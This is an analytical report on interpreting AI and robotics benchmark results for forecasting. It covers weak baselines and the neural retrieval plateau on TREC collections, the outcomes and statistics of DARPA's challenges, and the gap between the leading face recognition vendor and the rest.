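Many papers could report gains because researchers choose their own baseline, the system a new method has to beat. Suppose three groups start from a plain search system with a mean average precision of 0.22. One adds synonyms and gets 0.24, another adds query expansion and gets 0.245, and a third rewards matching phrases and gets 0.24. Each can publish a gain of 9% to 11%. But if all three mainly improve the ranking of the same documents, a system that combines them might score only 0.25.

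These invented scores are close to the real ones. Terrier, a free search system, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection with standard techniques. That was better than all but four of the results researchers published on the collection after Terrier's release in 2005.

In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues tested whether a gain over a weak baseline predicts a gain over a strong one. In one experiment, they took 71 runs from TREC's web search track and applied six methods for making search results more varied. A significant gain over a weak run was not a good predictor of a similar gain over a strong run, and some methods made strong runs worse. Testing a method on several weak baselines did not solve the problem.

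Kharazmi and colleagues also found a weakness in how readers had used the 2009 survey. TREC's best runs commonly used the full text of each topic, including a paragraph on what counts as relevant, while many later papers used only the title, typically two or three words. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared title-only results with TREC's best title-only runs, some papers beat those runs, and on two collections most did. The comparison with full-text runs had hidden some progress on short queries.

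The plateau was also specific to the task. Armstrong and colleagues found continuing improvement on topic distillation, a 2003 web task of finding the key pages on a broad subject. Commercial search engines had an even bigger advantage because they could learn from links between pages and the clicks of millions of users, which TREC's collections of news articles lacked.

### The 2019 repeat on Robust04

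Neural networks had transformed speech and face recognition by the mid-2010s, and many papers claimed that they improved text retrieval too. Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, doubted this for tasks without large amounts of user data. He picked two recent papers and tuned BM25 with query expansion on the same test. The older method matched the best neural model in one paper, with both scoring 0.297, and beat the best in the other by 0.299 to 0.272.

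Two examples are weak evidence about a whole field, so Lin and three colleagues surveyed it in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu et al., 2019). They gathered 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 with usable scores on Robust04, a collection from a 2004 TREC track that includes the topics of the last three main ad hoc rounds. The table shows some of the average precision scores they report.

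| Result on Robust04 | Average precision |
| --- | --- |
| Median title-only TREC entry, 2004 | 0.258 |
| DRMM, a neural model, as first published | 0.279 |
| Tuned BM25 with query expansion | 0.303 |
| The same with DRMM added | 0.315 |
| Best TREC entry, 2004 | 0.333 |
| Best published result, from 2009 | 0.369 |

The survey found no clear upward trend. A third of the papers used a baseline below the TREC median, and in 60% the best reported result was below the score of BM25 with query expansion at its default settings. Only six papers beat the best TREC entry of 2004. Some of the papers were about speed or theory rather than record scores, but that does not explain why attempts to set a record so rarely succeeded.

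The gain from the neural model DRMM depended on the baseline. Its developers reported a 9% improvement over a BM25 score of 0.255. When Yang and colleagues added it to a much stronger baseline, which scored 0.303, the improvement was 4%. This was still statistically significant, so the method had real value. The other four neural models they tried produced no significant gain.

Yang and colleagues trained these models only on TREC's relevance judgements. They suggested that these judgements might be too few to teach a network to match meanings rather than words.

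### Was there any room left to improve?

In *Ad Hoc IR* (2011), Trotman and Keeler proposed that scores had stopped rising because search engines already performed about as well as people. If so, the test was saturated, and the remaining errors were mostly differences of opinion about relevance.

Researchers used collections in which a second person had judged some of the documents. They treated the documents this person considered relevant as search results, put them in 10,000 random orders and scored each order against the first person's judgements. BM25 often scored within the range of these human results.

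The evidence was weak. In two of the collections, second assessors covered only four or five topics, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. On a larger TREC collection from 1997, the difference between BM25 and the second assessor was not significant, but it became significant when the two assessors swapped roles. On a collection from 1995, people did much better than BM25. Trotman and Keeler attribute this result to how NIST selected documents for the second assessors.

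Other evidence suggests that there was plenty of room for improvement. In the summer of 2003, 28 people from 12 organisations studied why seven leading research systems failed. They examined 45 difficult topics, each of which took 11 to 40 hours of work. Harman and Buckley report that existing technology should have been able to improve results significantly on well over half of them. But nobody knew how to tell in advance which technique a topic needed.

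When the systems failed on a topic, it was usually because they had all overlooked the same aspect of the question. These shared errors came from a weakness in the systems, though in other cases shared errors can be a sign of saturation.

The TREC-8 scores show even more clearly that the test could still measure much better performance than any automatic system had achieved. The best automatic run had a mean average precision of 0.330, while the best manual run had 0.469, which is 42% higher on the same documents and answer key. This was not an equal contest, because the rules let people look at results and revise their searches. Kharazmi and colleagues also cite a 2011 study in which researchers searched for the ideal wording of each query and nearly doubled the baseline's score. They needed the answers to find that wording, but the result shows that the search engine could do much better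 with the right words.

A central limitation of the older methods was that they relied on the query and the document using the same words. BM25 scores a document zero if it shares no words with the query, even if it is about the right subject. Lin, Nogueira and Yates give the example of someone who searches for a "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote about "star-crossed lovers". Query expansion helps only if the first search finds some suitable documents.

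### How pretrained models ended the plateau

BERT, a language model that Google released in late 2018, offered a way around this. It had learned how words relate to one another by filling in missing words in a large amount of ordinary text. Researchers then trained it further to judge relevance. In a typical system, BM25 first finds candidate passages. BERT processes the query together with each candidate and estimates how likely the passage is to be relevant, and the system sorts the candidates by that estimate.

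In March 2019, Yang, Zhang and Lin reported in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* the highest average precision on Robust04 of any neural method they knew of. Voorhees and colleagues note that later neural systems beat the best entry from the original 2004 round. The old collection could therefore still be used to measure improvement when the plateau ended, which is strong evidence that it had not been saturated.

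Lin, who had helped write both this paper and the sceptical survey, changed his mind about neural methods. About a year after his original essay, he published a recantation, *The neural hype, justified!*, in the December 2019 issue of the same journal.

TREC's Deep Learning track, which began in 2019, tested these methods with much more training data. It used MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of real Bing search queries with hundreds of thousands of human labels. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues, 2020) reports that most neural models beat traditional ones when they had enough training data. As in face and speaker recognition, the new methods and the larger supply of data arrived together, so we can't tell from the track's results how much each contributed.

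The table gives later results on the track's 2019 passage collection, which has 43 judged queries. The scores come from Parry and colleagues. SPLADE is a neural search method that can add related words to queries and documents. In the two rows below SPLADE, a neural search system, ColBERT, finds candidate passages and a large language model ranks them. The last row ranks passages by the average of two new human judges' relevance grades. All the results exclude passages that the original assessors did not judge.

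| Ranking method | Share of the top 10 that is relevant | Share of relevant passages in the top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 41% | 65% |
| SPLADE | 63% | 69% |
| ColBERT and RankZephyr | 70% | 67% |
| ColBERT and GPT-4o | 73% | 67% |
| New human judges | 71% | 86% |

Each figure for the top ten has a margin of error of roughly 9 or 10 percentage points. The gap between BM25 and the neural methods is much larger, but the differences among the language models and the human judges are well within that margin. BM25 is a fairly weak baseline here because it has no query expansion.

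Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track*, found a larger gap between the best neural systems and traditional ones in 2022 than in earlier years. They could not say how much of this was progress, because they had also changed how they selected queries to make the queries harder.

### Whether old collections can score new systems

The remaining worry was that pooling had hidden earlier progress by neural methods, or was still hiding some. Voorhees and colleagues tested this on TREC-8 in 2022. They made five new runs, two based on BM25 and three on different types of neural model, and added 52 runs from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pools. NIST's assessors judged any documents in each run's top 50 that had not been judged before.

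Of these 3,842 documents, only 158 were relevant. The researchers added them to the answer key and ranked all 134 runs again. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.993 for mean average precision, so more than 99% of pairs of runs stayed in the same order. No run had found more than 23 of the new relevant documents, which is less than one for every two topics.

| Run on TREC-8 | Original answer key | Expanded answer key |
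| --- | --- | --- |
| Best manual run, 1999 | 0.469 | 0.459 |
| Best automatic run, 1999 | 0.330 | 0.326 |
| BM25 with query expansion | 0.275 | 0.272 |
| Best new neural run | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| BM25 | 0.252 | 0.250 |

Missing judgements therefore did not lower the scores of these neural runs. The scores are surprisingly low, though. Even the best run did no better than query expansion and much worse than the leading system of 1999. The researchers had trained the models on MS MARCO and used them on 1990s news articles without tuning. This table is better evidence about the relevance judgements than about what neural methods could achieve, but a forecaster who saw only the table might think that the plateau had continued.

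A stronger neural system might find more of the missing documents. Voorhees and colleagues think this is unlikely to have a serious effect, because the system would have to rank many unseen relevant documents above most of the known ones, and do so on many topics.

The result may not apply to collections with shallower pools. Yilmaz and colleagues studied pools much shallower than those of TREC-8 and found that answer keys built only from traditional systems' results were less reliable for scoring neural ones. The size of the collection also matters. In 2021, the Deep Learning track's passage collection became nearly 16 times larger, and many queries had more relevant passages than NIST had the resources to judge. Craswell and colleagues say that this raised serious concerns about reusing the collection and about scores bunching near the top. For 2022, NIST started with 250 new queries and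 kept 76, rejecting those with too many relevant passages, among others.

### When a collection wears out

A collection can also become less useful when researchers use it too often. Parry and colleagues examined this for the Deep Learning track's 2019 collection, which 32 papers at two conferences cited in 2024 alone. Researchers can overfit to a popular collection without training on its answers, because they tend to adopt models that score well on it and use them to train the next generation. The new models can then inherit a bias toward one group of assessors' opinions.

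To test for this, Parry and colleagues had eight retrieval researchers judge the collection again, two to a query. The queries came with no explanation of what the user wanted, so the judges could not tell, for instance, whether "dog day afternoon meaning" referred to the phrase or the film. Their agreement with the original assessors was low, but the systems again ranked in nearly the same order (Kendall's tau of about 0.9). The main exceptions were large language models and systems trained to imitate them, some of which lost several places under the new judgements.

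The researchers also scored the new judges as if they were search systems, using nDCG@10. This measure divides the relevance grade of each of the top ten passages by log2(rank + 1), adds up the results and divides the sum by the highest possible sum. For instance, if there are only three passages and a system ranks them so that their grades are 3, 0 and 2, the sum is 3 + 0 + 2/2 = 4. The ideal order gives 3 + 2/1.58 + 0 = 4.26, so the score is 4/4.26 = 0.94.

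The human judges scored 0.81 when the researchers averaged their grades, 0.76 when they took the lower grade, and 0.79 when they took the higher one. The leading systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest treating 0.81 as a practical upper limit, because a system that scored much higher might just be predicting the original assessors' personal views. If scores stay near 0.80, that will be weak evidence about whether retrieval is still improving.

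The limit applies to the order of the first few results. People still had 86% of the relevant passages in their top 100, compared with 67% for the systems based on language models. The human judges had an advantage, because they read a prepared set of passages instead of searching millions. Even so, recall is a better measure of further progress on this collection than the top ten results.

### Answer keys for written answers

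Pooling is harder to apply to most of TREC's 2026 tracks, in which language models write answers. Once an assessor has judged a document, that judgement can be reused for every later system that returns it. A system that writes answers produces new text each time, so someone has to judge that text or break it into checkable claims.

A language model could judge relevance cheaply, using the same instructions every year. However, NIST's Ian Soboroff advised against this in a 2024 paper, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, which Parry and colleagues cite. One problem is that the judge's ability limits what the test can measure. If the model mislabels 10 out of 100 passages, a perfect system would lose points on those ten, while a copy of the judge would get full marks. A system that shares the judge's training may also make the same mistakes.

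If organisers replace the judging model with a newer one, the test changes, so they need to rescore old answers with the new model before forecasters can compare scores across years. A sample of human judgements from each round would help show whether rising scores reflect better answers or just closer agreement with the judging model.

### What forecasters could have inferred in 2009 and 2019

In 2009, the evidence supported a forecast of little or no progress over the next few years for automatic systems that searched news articles without user data. On Robust04, that forecast would have held for almost a decade. The evidence did not support a claim that retrieval had reached its limit, because the TREC-8 results, public for years, showed the best manual run far ahead of the best automatic one. The failure analysis, which also appeared in 2009, was further evidence against a limit. A forecaster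 also could not conclude that web search had stopped improving, since web search engines had information that the ad hoc collections lacked.

By mid-2019, even more years of results supported a forecast of no improvement, but that forecast was about to fail. Yang and colleagues published their survey that July, with a trend line that showed no improvement, and wrote that no recent neural method came close to the 2009 record. They also mentioned a new BERT-based system, which was missing from the chart because its developers had not reported average precision. That system scored 0.538 on another measure, nDCG@20, which was 14% higher than the 0.472 of the best neural result in the survey's own experiments.

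This result alone would not have justified a confident forecast of rapid progress, especially in a field with so many disappointing claims. But the score was high in absolute terms, so a weak baseline could not explain it. The BERT results from March also suggested progress, and large training sets had recently become available. A careful forecaster would have given substantial weight to the possibility that the long plateau was ending, even though the trend across more than a hundred papers was flat.

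## Reading the results of DARPA's challenges

Researchers could use TREC's old collections to check what a twenty-year plateau had meant. DARPA's challenges leave much less to check, because in each final a small number of machines attempt one course over a few days. The challenges still matter to forecasters because they are often the first public demonstration that a machine can do a task at all. But it is hard to judge how much forecasters can infer from a success or failure about later years and other conditions.

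### Pass marks, small fields and changing tasks

NIST and TREC report how well each system did. A prize challenge often also has a pass mark, which organisers tend to set near the limit of what they think is possible. Whether a system passes therefore depends partly on the organisers' forecast. A failure can mean that the technology is weak or that DARPA set the mark too optimistically.

DARPA's Lift Challenge of August 2026 shows what pass/fail records and rankings can leave out, although it tested aircraft design rather than AI. DARPA wanted a drone that could carry four times its own weight, when multirotor drones typically carry no more than their own weight. Terrill (2026), in *DARPA came close to finding a drone that can lift four times*, reports that the winner carried 112.4 pounds with a 29.3-pound aircraft, a ratio of 3.84. Nobody passed, so DARPA halved the main prizes (DroneXL,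 2026). A forecaster who records only passes and failures would count this as a failure, even though the winner was only about 4% short. Another drone reached 9.63, the highest ratio of the competition, but it isn't in the ranking because it did not complete a scored run.

DARPA's challenges also have few competitors. The robot finals described below had between 8 and 23 teams. The Lift Challenge was unusually large, with 61 of the 124 invited teams flying. Teams in the same event all face the same course, so one badly placed obstacle can affect every result. DARPA usually changes the task afterwards, so there are rarely later scores for comparison.

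### The driving challenges of 2004, 2005 and 2007

The driving challenges come closest to a series, because DARPA ran the desert race twice.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets on a former air base |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
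| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |

In DARPA's March 2004 Grand Challenge, the vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team went furthest, covering 5% of the route. It misjudged a switchback by six inches and ran aground, according to Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. The next vehicle got stuck in an embankment (Nagle, 2004, *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*). Only eight vehicles got past the starting gate, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

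Even the robot that drove 7.4 miles relied partly on human preparation. The rules banned human help only during the race, and Scientific American reported that none of the other robots carried such detailed and carefully prepared route instructions.

Five vehicles completed the desert course in DARPA's second Grand Challenge, nineteen months after the first. DARPA (2006) reported the results for all 23 finalists to Congress. Stanford University's Stanley won at an average of 19.1 miles per hour, about 11 minutes ahead of the Red Team. Four vehicles met the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a large truck called TerraMax, stopped at sunset for the safety of the crew following it and finished the next day. Most finalists still did badly, and the median finalist covered 26 miles, a fifth of the course.

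The 2007 Urban Challenge replaced the desert with a mock city, where vehicles had to obey traffic laws, park, and deal with junctions, human drivers and one another. Carnegie Mellon won in 4 hours 10 minutes, followed by Stanford in 4 hours 29 minutes and Virginia Tech in 4 hours 37 minutes. The vehicles from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, but both finished.

### What changed between 2004 and 2005

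DARPA's report describes the 2005 race as largely a contest of software, since every vehicle that started was mechanically capable of finishing. The remaining problem was telling passable ground from impassable, and DARPA credited software that learned this from repeated exposure. Teams also had more time to test. Stanford's team formed in July 2004, had its first complete system running by December, and drove many hundreds of miles autonomously before the race.

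Applications rose from 106 to 195, the prize doubled to $2 million, and DARPA staff visited 118 teams to watch their vehicles drive a standard short course. DARPA then invited 43 teams to an eight-day qualifying event and chose the best 23 as finalists. The larger field and more thorough screening would have produced somewhat better finalists even if no individual team had improved.

The course also changed, which makes the distances hard to compare. In 2004 the leading vehicle met mountain switchbacks at mile 7. The 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and became gradually harder, ending with the steep, narrow descent of Beer Bottle Pass. A vehicle that could handle flat ground but not mountain roads would have stopped within ten miles in 2004 but could have gone much further in 2005. DARPA points out that all but one of the 2005 finalists beat the 7 miles of 2004, but part of that gain may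 come from the order of the obstacles. The five finishers are better evidence of progress because they also got through the pass.

The finish counts alone leave some doubt that the vehicles improved between the 2004 and 2005 races. The two races had 38 starts and five finishes, all in 2005. If the two fields had been equally capable and luck had decided which five vehicles finished, all five would have come from the 2005 race about 7% of the time. The case for rapid improvement therefore also rests on results from the 2005 qualifying course. The first vehicle to attempt the course completed it, which DARPA took as a sign that the field was much more advanced than the year before, and 22 other teams also completed it at least once.

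### What a forecaster could have concluded after each race

After the 2004 race, a careful forecaster would have expected large improvements at the second attempt but been unsure whether anyone would finish. The best vehicle had failed after 5% of the route and most had hardly started, so a desert crossing could have seemed many years away. But this was a first attempt, and a small steering error and an embankment had stopped the two leaders. More testing might well fix such problems, and DARPA announced almost at once that it would hold the race again.

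Extrapolating from the best distances in October 2005 would have greatly overestimated progress. The calculation is meaningless because the 2005 distance, 132 miles, was the length of the course, and the 2004 distance, 7.4 miles, depended on where the first difficult switchback was. The increase took 19 months, which is a doubling every 4.6 months. At that pace, the best vehicle of November 2007 would have driven almost 6,000 miles.

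The winning time cannot be used to measure the rate of progress either. DARPA set speed limits of between 10 and 40 miles per hour along the route, and a vehicle driving at those limits needed about six hours. Stanley took only 15% longer. Even a much better vehicle could not have beaten it by a full hour, so times were already close to the minimum in the first successful race.

The 2005 result supported a narrower claim, that several different vehicles could cross this kind of desert without a driver on a closed route under controlled conditions. DARPA gave each team the route two hours before its start, as a series of points with speed limits and route widths. It kept teams out of the area from late July, and a crew with a remote stop switch followed each vehicle. DARPA acknowledged in its own report that building a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments was still a challenge.

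The 2007 Urban Challenge showed that driverless cars could also drive at low speed among other vehicles on closed streets. The first driverless taxi service open to the general public started on public roads in 2020, 13 years later.

### One finish and the success rate behind it

Suppose a vehicle has the same chance of finishing each time it attempts a course. If that chance is 5%, it will still finish a single attempt one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, one finish in one attempt only rules out success rates below 5%. After n finishes in n attempts, the bound is

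lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1/n).

| Finishes in a row | Lowest plausible success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

This does not mean that a rate near 5% is likely. A forecaster who started by treating every success rate as equally probable would, after one finish, give the next attempt a two in three chance of success. That estimate comes largely from the starting assumption. Without such an assumption, it would take 299 successes in a row to support a claim of 99% reliability.

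If failures happen at a constant rate per mile, Stanley's 132 miles without a failure only rule out a rate worse than one every 44 miles. Together, the 23 finalists drove about 1,110 miles and 18 failed to finish, which is one failure every 62 miles. If all the vehicles had shared that rate, each would have had a 12% chance of finishing, and about three would have finished. Five did, which is consistent with some vehicles being clearly better than others.

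A winner's record also looks better than it should, because we single out the winner after seeing the results. If 23 vehicles each have a 10% chance of finishing, there is a 91% chance that at least one will finish. Estimating that vehicle's reliability from its finish ignores the other 22 attempts. In 2005, five of 23 vehicles finished, which is compatible with a success rate of about 7% to 44% for a vehicle picked at random from a similar field. This range is probably too narrow, because it treats the starts as independent, and two of the five finishers came from the same Carnegie Mellon effort.

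The best evidence on reliability comes from the qualifying event, where vehicles repeated a 2.5-mile course. DARPA reports that 23 of the 43 teams finished at least one run, but only 5 completed all three, so the other 18 failed at least once. If the 23 teams were equally good, a success rate of about 59% per run would produce that split. The course was less than a fiftieth as long as the race, and the route was known in advance.

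### Congress's goal for 2015

Congress had set a target for unmanned vehicles before the first of these races, and DARPA cited it as a reason for holding them. The target is useful because it was public and included a date and a number, and its exact wording turned out to matter.

Section 220 of U.S. Congress' *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000) made it a goal of the armed forces that, by 2015, "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". A parallel goal covered a third of long-range strike aircraft by 2010. The ground vehicle goal was less demanding than it sounds. A vehicle steered by a soldier from a distance would count, because the goal refers to remotely controlled technology and the definitions accept remote control as well as partial and full autonomy. The goal also covered only vehicles that the Army acquired through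 its Future Combat System, a planned new generation of vehicles, which excluded the thousands of tanks and troop carriers already in service.

Later descriptions dropped the definition. In 2002 the National Academies wrote that Congress had required at least one in three future Army systems to be unmanned. The *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012), from the military's ground robotics office (RS JPO), gave the goal as a third of *all* ground systems. A forecaster who took the question from either summary would have been predicting something different from the goal set in the law.

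The goal failed under any of these readings. Before the deadline, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said that the Army would fall well short. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports her view that the target had been "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and technically difficult, although unmanned vehicles had been useful for some jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs. Under the statutory definition, the target had lost the vehicles it applied to years earlier, because the Pentagon began cancelling Future Combat System vehicles in 2009, as DefenceTalk describes. In June 2026, more than a decade after the deadline, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) described a Marine Corps production contract for fully autonomous vehicles as the first of its kind.

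The National Academies warned in 2002 that it was unclear whether the technology could develop fast enough for the Army's schedule. Updating strongly on the 2005 success, which seemed to answer that doubt, would have made a forecast about the 2015 goal less accurate. The desert crossing removed one technical objection but had little bearing on whether the Army could afford the vehicles, use them in combat or keep the programme going. Official confidence was also a poor guide. In July 2012, three years after the cancellations began, RS JPO still described itself as poised to lead in implementing the goal.

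### Robots that work with people

In the driving races, nobody was allowed to steer a vehicle after the start. Later robot challenges let people help more, so their scores measure how well people and machines performed together.

The final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, held in California in June 2015, simulated the response to an industrial disaster. Each of the 23 robots had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Three teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST, from South Korea, took 44 minutes 28 seconds, the Florida institute IHMC 50 minutes 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue 55 minutes 15 seconds.

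Human operators directed the robots remotely throughout. DARPA interrupted the main data connection for up to 30 seconds at a time during the indoor tasks, which forced the robots to do some things on their own, but people still made many of the decisions. A perfect score was therefore evidence that a skilled crew could get a robot through the course over a poor connection, but weak evidence about what the robot could do alone.

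Each team had one run on each of two days, and DARPA counted the better one. KAIST and IHMC both completed seven tasks on the first day and all eight on the second. If DARPA had allowed only the first run, Tartan Rescue would have won, so the order of the top three depended on the two-run rule as well as on the quality of the robots.

In the Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots explored tunnels, an underground urban area and caves. For the final in September 2021, DARPA built a course inside a Kentucky cavern and hid 40 objects in it, such as backpacks, mobile phones and heated dummies. Robots had 60 minutes to find them and report each location to within five metres. One person per team could supervise the robots when communications allowed. Two of the eight teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, scored 23 points each, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break because its last successful report came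 earlier. MARBLE came third with 18 points.

A score out of 40 is more informative than a pass or a failure, since it shows that even the best teams missed over two fifths of the objects. But it is still a poor basis for ranking teams, because three events on different courses had three different winners. Explorer won the preliminary event in a mine in 2019, and CoSTAR won the one in an unfinished power plant in 2020, but they came fourth and fifth in the final. A forecaster who predicted each time that the latest winner would win again would have been wrong twice.

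In the Triage Challenge, which reached its final in 2026, robots and drones find casualties and assess their injuries. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the final scenario, in which a tornado has struck an outdoor market and left 54 simulated casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and cellars. The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won $1.5 million with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

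The Triage Challenge held an event each year from 2024 to 2026, but like other challenges, it lacks a series of comparable scores. DART, the leading team in the first two years, scored 92.5 in 2024, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, and 728 in 2025, according to DARPA. The 2024 figure is the average of the team's best two runs out of three. In 2025, DARPA instead added up two runs, giving points for each correctly identified part of an injury and subtracting penalties for wrong answers, so the eightfold rise is not evidence of progress. The format changed again for 2026. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes one lane with four separately scored stages, from locating casualties to measuring vital signs, and another that scores how well the machines work with human medics.

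The 2025 results also show how much one team's score can vary within a single event:

| Team | First run | Second run | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |

DART won the first run by a wide margin but came fourth in the second. UAS-DTU came sixth in the first run and finished one point behind the winner, Coordinated Robotics, in the second. An observer who saw only the second run would have named Coordinated Robotics the best team and would not have recognized DART as a contender. Two runs are too few to tell whether the scenarios suited different teams or DART just performed poorly in the second.

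### Counts and costs in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge needed no physical course, so DARPA could set dozens of tasks instead of one. Seven finalists entered automated systems that searched real open-source software for security flaws, including ones the organisers had planted, and wrote patches. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), says the rules strictly prohibited human interaction, so these results are easier to attribute to the software than the results of the robot finals.

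| Planted flaws | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |

The counts for the semifinal come from DARPA (2024), and the counts for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, compared with one in the semifinal.

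DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the total to 63, so the 54 flaws that the systems found went from 77% of the total to 86%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* still has the old total. The corrected announcement also says that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 68% is the share of all planted flaws. Teams patched 43 of the 54 flaws they found, or 80%. In the semifinal, the systems patched 15 of the 22 flaws they found, or 68%, so patching improved much less than finding did.

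All the counts combine the teams' results. A flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, so 86% is what an agency might expect from running all seven. The winner alone found at most 86%, and probably less.

The two rounds don't give a reliable rate of progress. The share of planted flaws that every system missed fell from 63% to 14% in a year, a halving time of under six months, but the rounds differed in several ways. The planted flaws were different, and they were spread over 5 software projects in the semifinal and 28 in the final. The field of competitors also changed, and the finalists had much more to spend. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their language models, compared with $5,000 for the semifinal. The improvement was probably real, given its size, but it is impossible to tell from these numbers how much of it came from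 better systems.

DARPA's headline cost of about $152 per task understates the cost of finding and fixing a new flaw. DARPA divided spending by successful tasks, and a success could be a demonstrated flaw, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched. This figure overstates what one system would cost, because the seven teams duplicated one another's work. Neither figure includes the two years of development.

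Unlike most challenge results, these came with a follow-up outside the competition. DARPA offered the finalists up to $200,000 each to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is good evidence that the systems work on software that the organisers did not prepare. We can't calculate a success rate from it, because nobody knows how many flaws those projects contained.

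The AI Cyber Challenge could also become more like an evaluation series. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and planned to publish the challenge tasks. Researchers could then run the 2025 systems on new tasks, as Cornell did with its old SMART versions, or run newer systems on the old tasks. Rerunning the 2025 systems requires the commercial language models behind them to still be available. Testing newer systems on the old tasks is a fair comparison only if their models have not already seen the published answers.

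## Estimating the gap between the best entry and systems in use

The AI Cyber Challenge finalists were finding flaws in real software within months of the final, but most of the technologies that NIST and DARPA test take much longer to reach ordinary users. A police force's face recognition software may be years behind the leading entry because its supplier is not the leader, because its photographs are worse than those in the test, or because it bought the software long ago. A forecaster should estimate the effect of each cause separately, and face recognition has the best records for doing so.

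### The leading entry and the other developers

By June 2018, at least 28 of the about 40 developers in NIST's exact repeat of its 2013 face search test had beaten the best 2013 algorithm. Roughly three in ten were still behind a rival's software from almost five years earlier. Grother and colleagues found miss rates from 0.2% to about 50% and warned buyers that face recognition was far from a commodity.

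The halving time converts a difference in error rates into a lag:

lag = halving time × log2(follower's error rate ÷ leader's error rate).

The table applies this to each developer's best algorithm on the repeated test, with the halving time of 13.5 months calculated earlier.

| Developer | Miss rate | Lag behind the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, June 2018 | 0.23% | |
| Tenth best, June 2018 | 0.8% | 2 years |
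| Median, June 2018 | About 2% | 3 to 4 years |
| Leader, October 2013 | 4.1% | 4.7 years |

The estimate of the median developer's lag assumes that the leading error rate fell steadily from 2013 to 2018. Microsoft had a miss rate of 0.3% in early 2018, so the leading rate must have fallen below 2% before then. If most of the progress came in 2016 and 2017, the median developer was only a year or two behind.

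Stricter operating points widen the gap. When NIST limited false positives, only about 19 companies beat the best 2013 result, so the median developer was more than four and a half years behind the best.

The gap can also widen when photographs are harder to match. When the search photograph was two years newer than the one on file, Microsoft's algorithm missed 0.32% of people and one from the Chinese company Megvii missed 0.94%, about three times as many. When it was 18 years newer, Microsoft's missed 1.6% and Megvii's missed 11.1%, about seven times as many. An agency with old photographs on file therefore loses more accuracy by choosing a weaker supplier.

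Some of the spread reflects deliberate choices. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) reports that one of NEC's algorithms processed photographs much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people. A buyer who needs speed may accept more errors, which may make new software look old.

A developer's position can also change quickly. Most developers that entered both rounds of the 2018 test halved their errors between February and June, and Neurotechnology cut its errors by a factor of five.

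The spread among developers has since narrowed. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes vendors competing on scalability, profile matching and real-world performance as the accuracy gaps shrink. A low rank may now mean only a small difference in accuracy. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, one new entry ranked 112th even though it missed only 1.08% of matching pairs of border photographs, at one false match per million. Ranks can also change a lot between versions of an algorithm. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that a new algorithm from Entrust, which sells identity checks, ranked 178th in one category in January 2026, up from 289th for its predecessor.

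When progress on a test slows, the lag in years between two developers becomes misleading, and the ratio of their error rates is more informative. Klare's comparison of verification algorithms implied that error rates on border kiosk photographs halve every eight years. At that pace, a developer with 1.5 times the leader's error rate is 4.7 years behind, even if both error rates are so low that few users would notice the difference.

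### Test conditions and field conditions

NIST's lowest error rates come from portraits of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Grother and colleagues warned in 2020 that accuracy declines without a proper photographic setting and quality checks. They also advised readers to add an operational error rate for records that no algorithm can match, such as files that contain no face.

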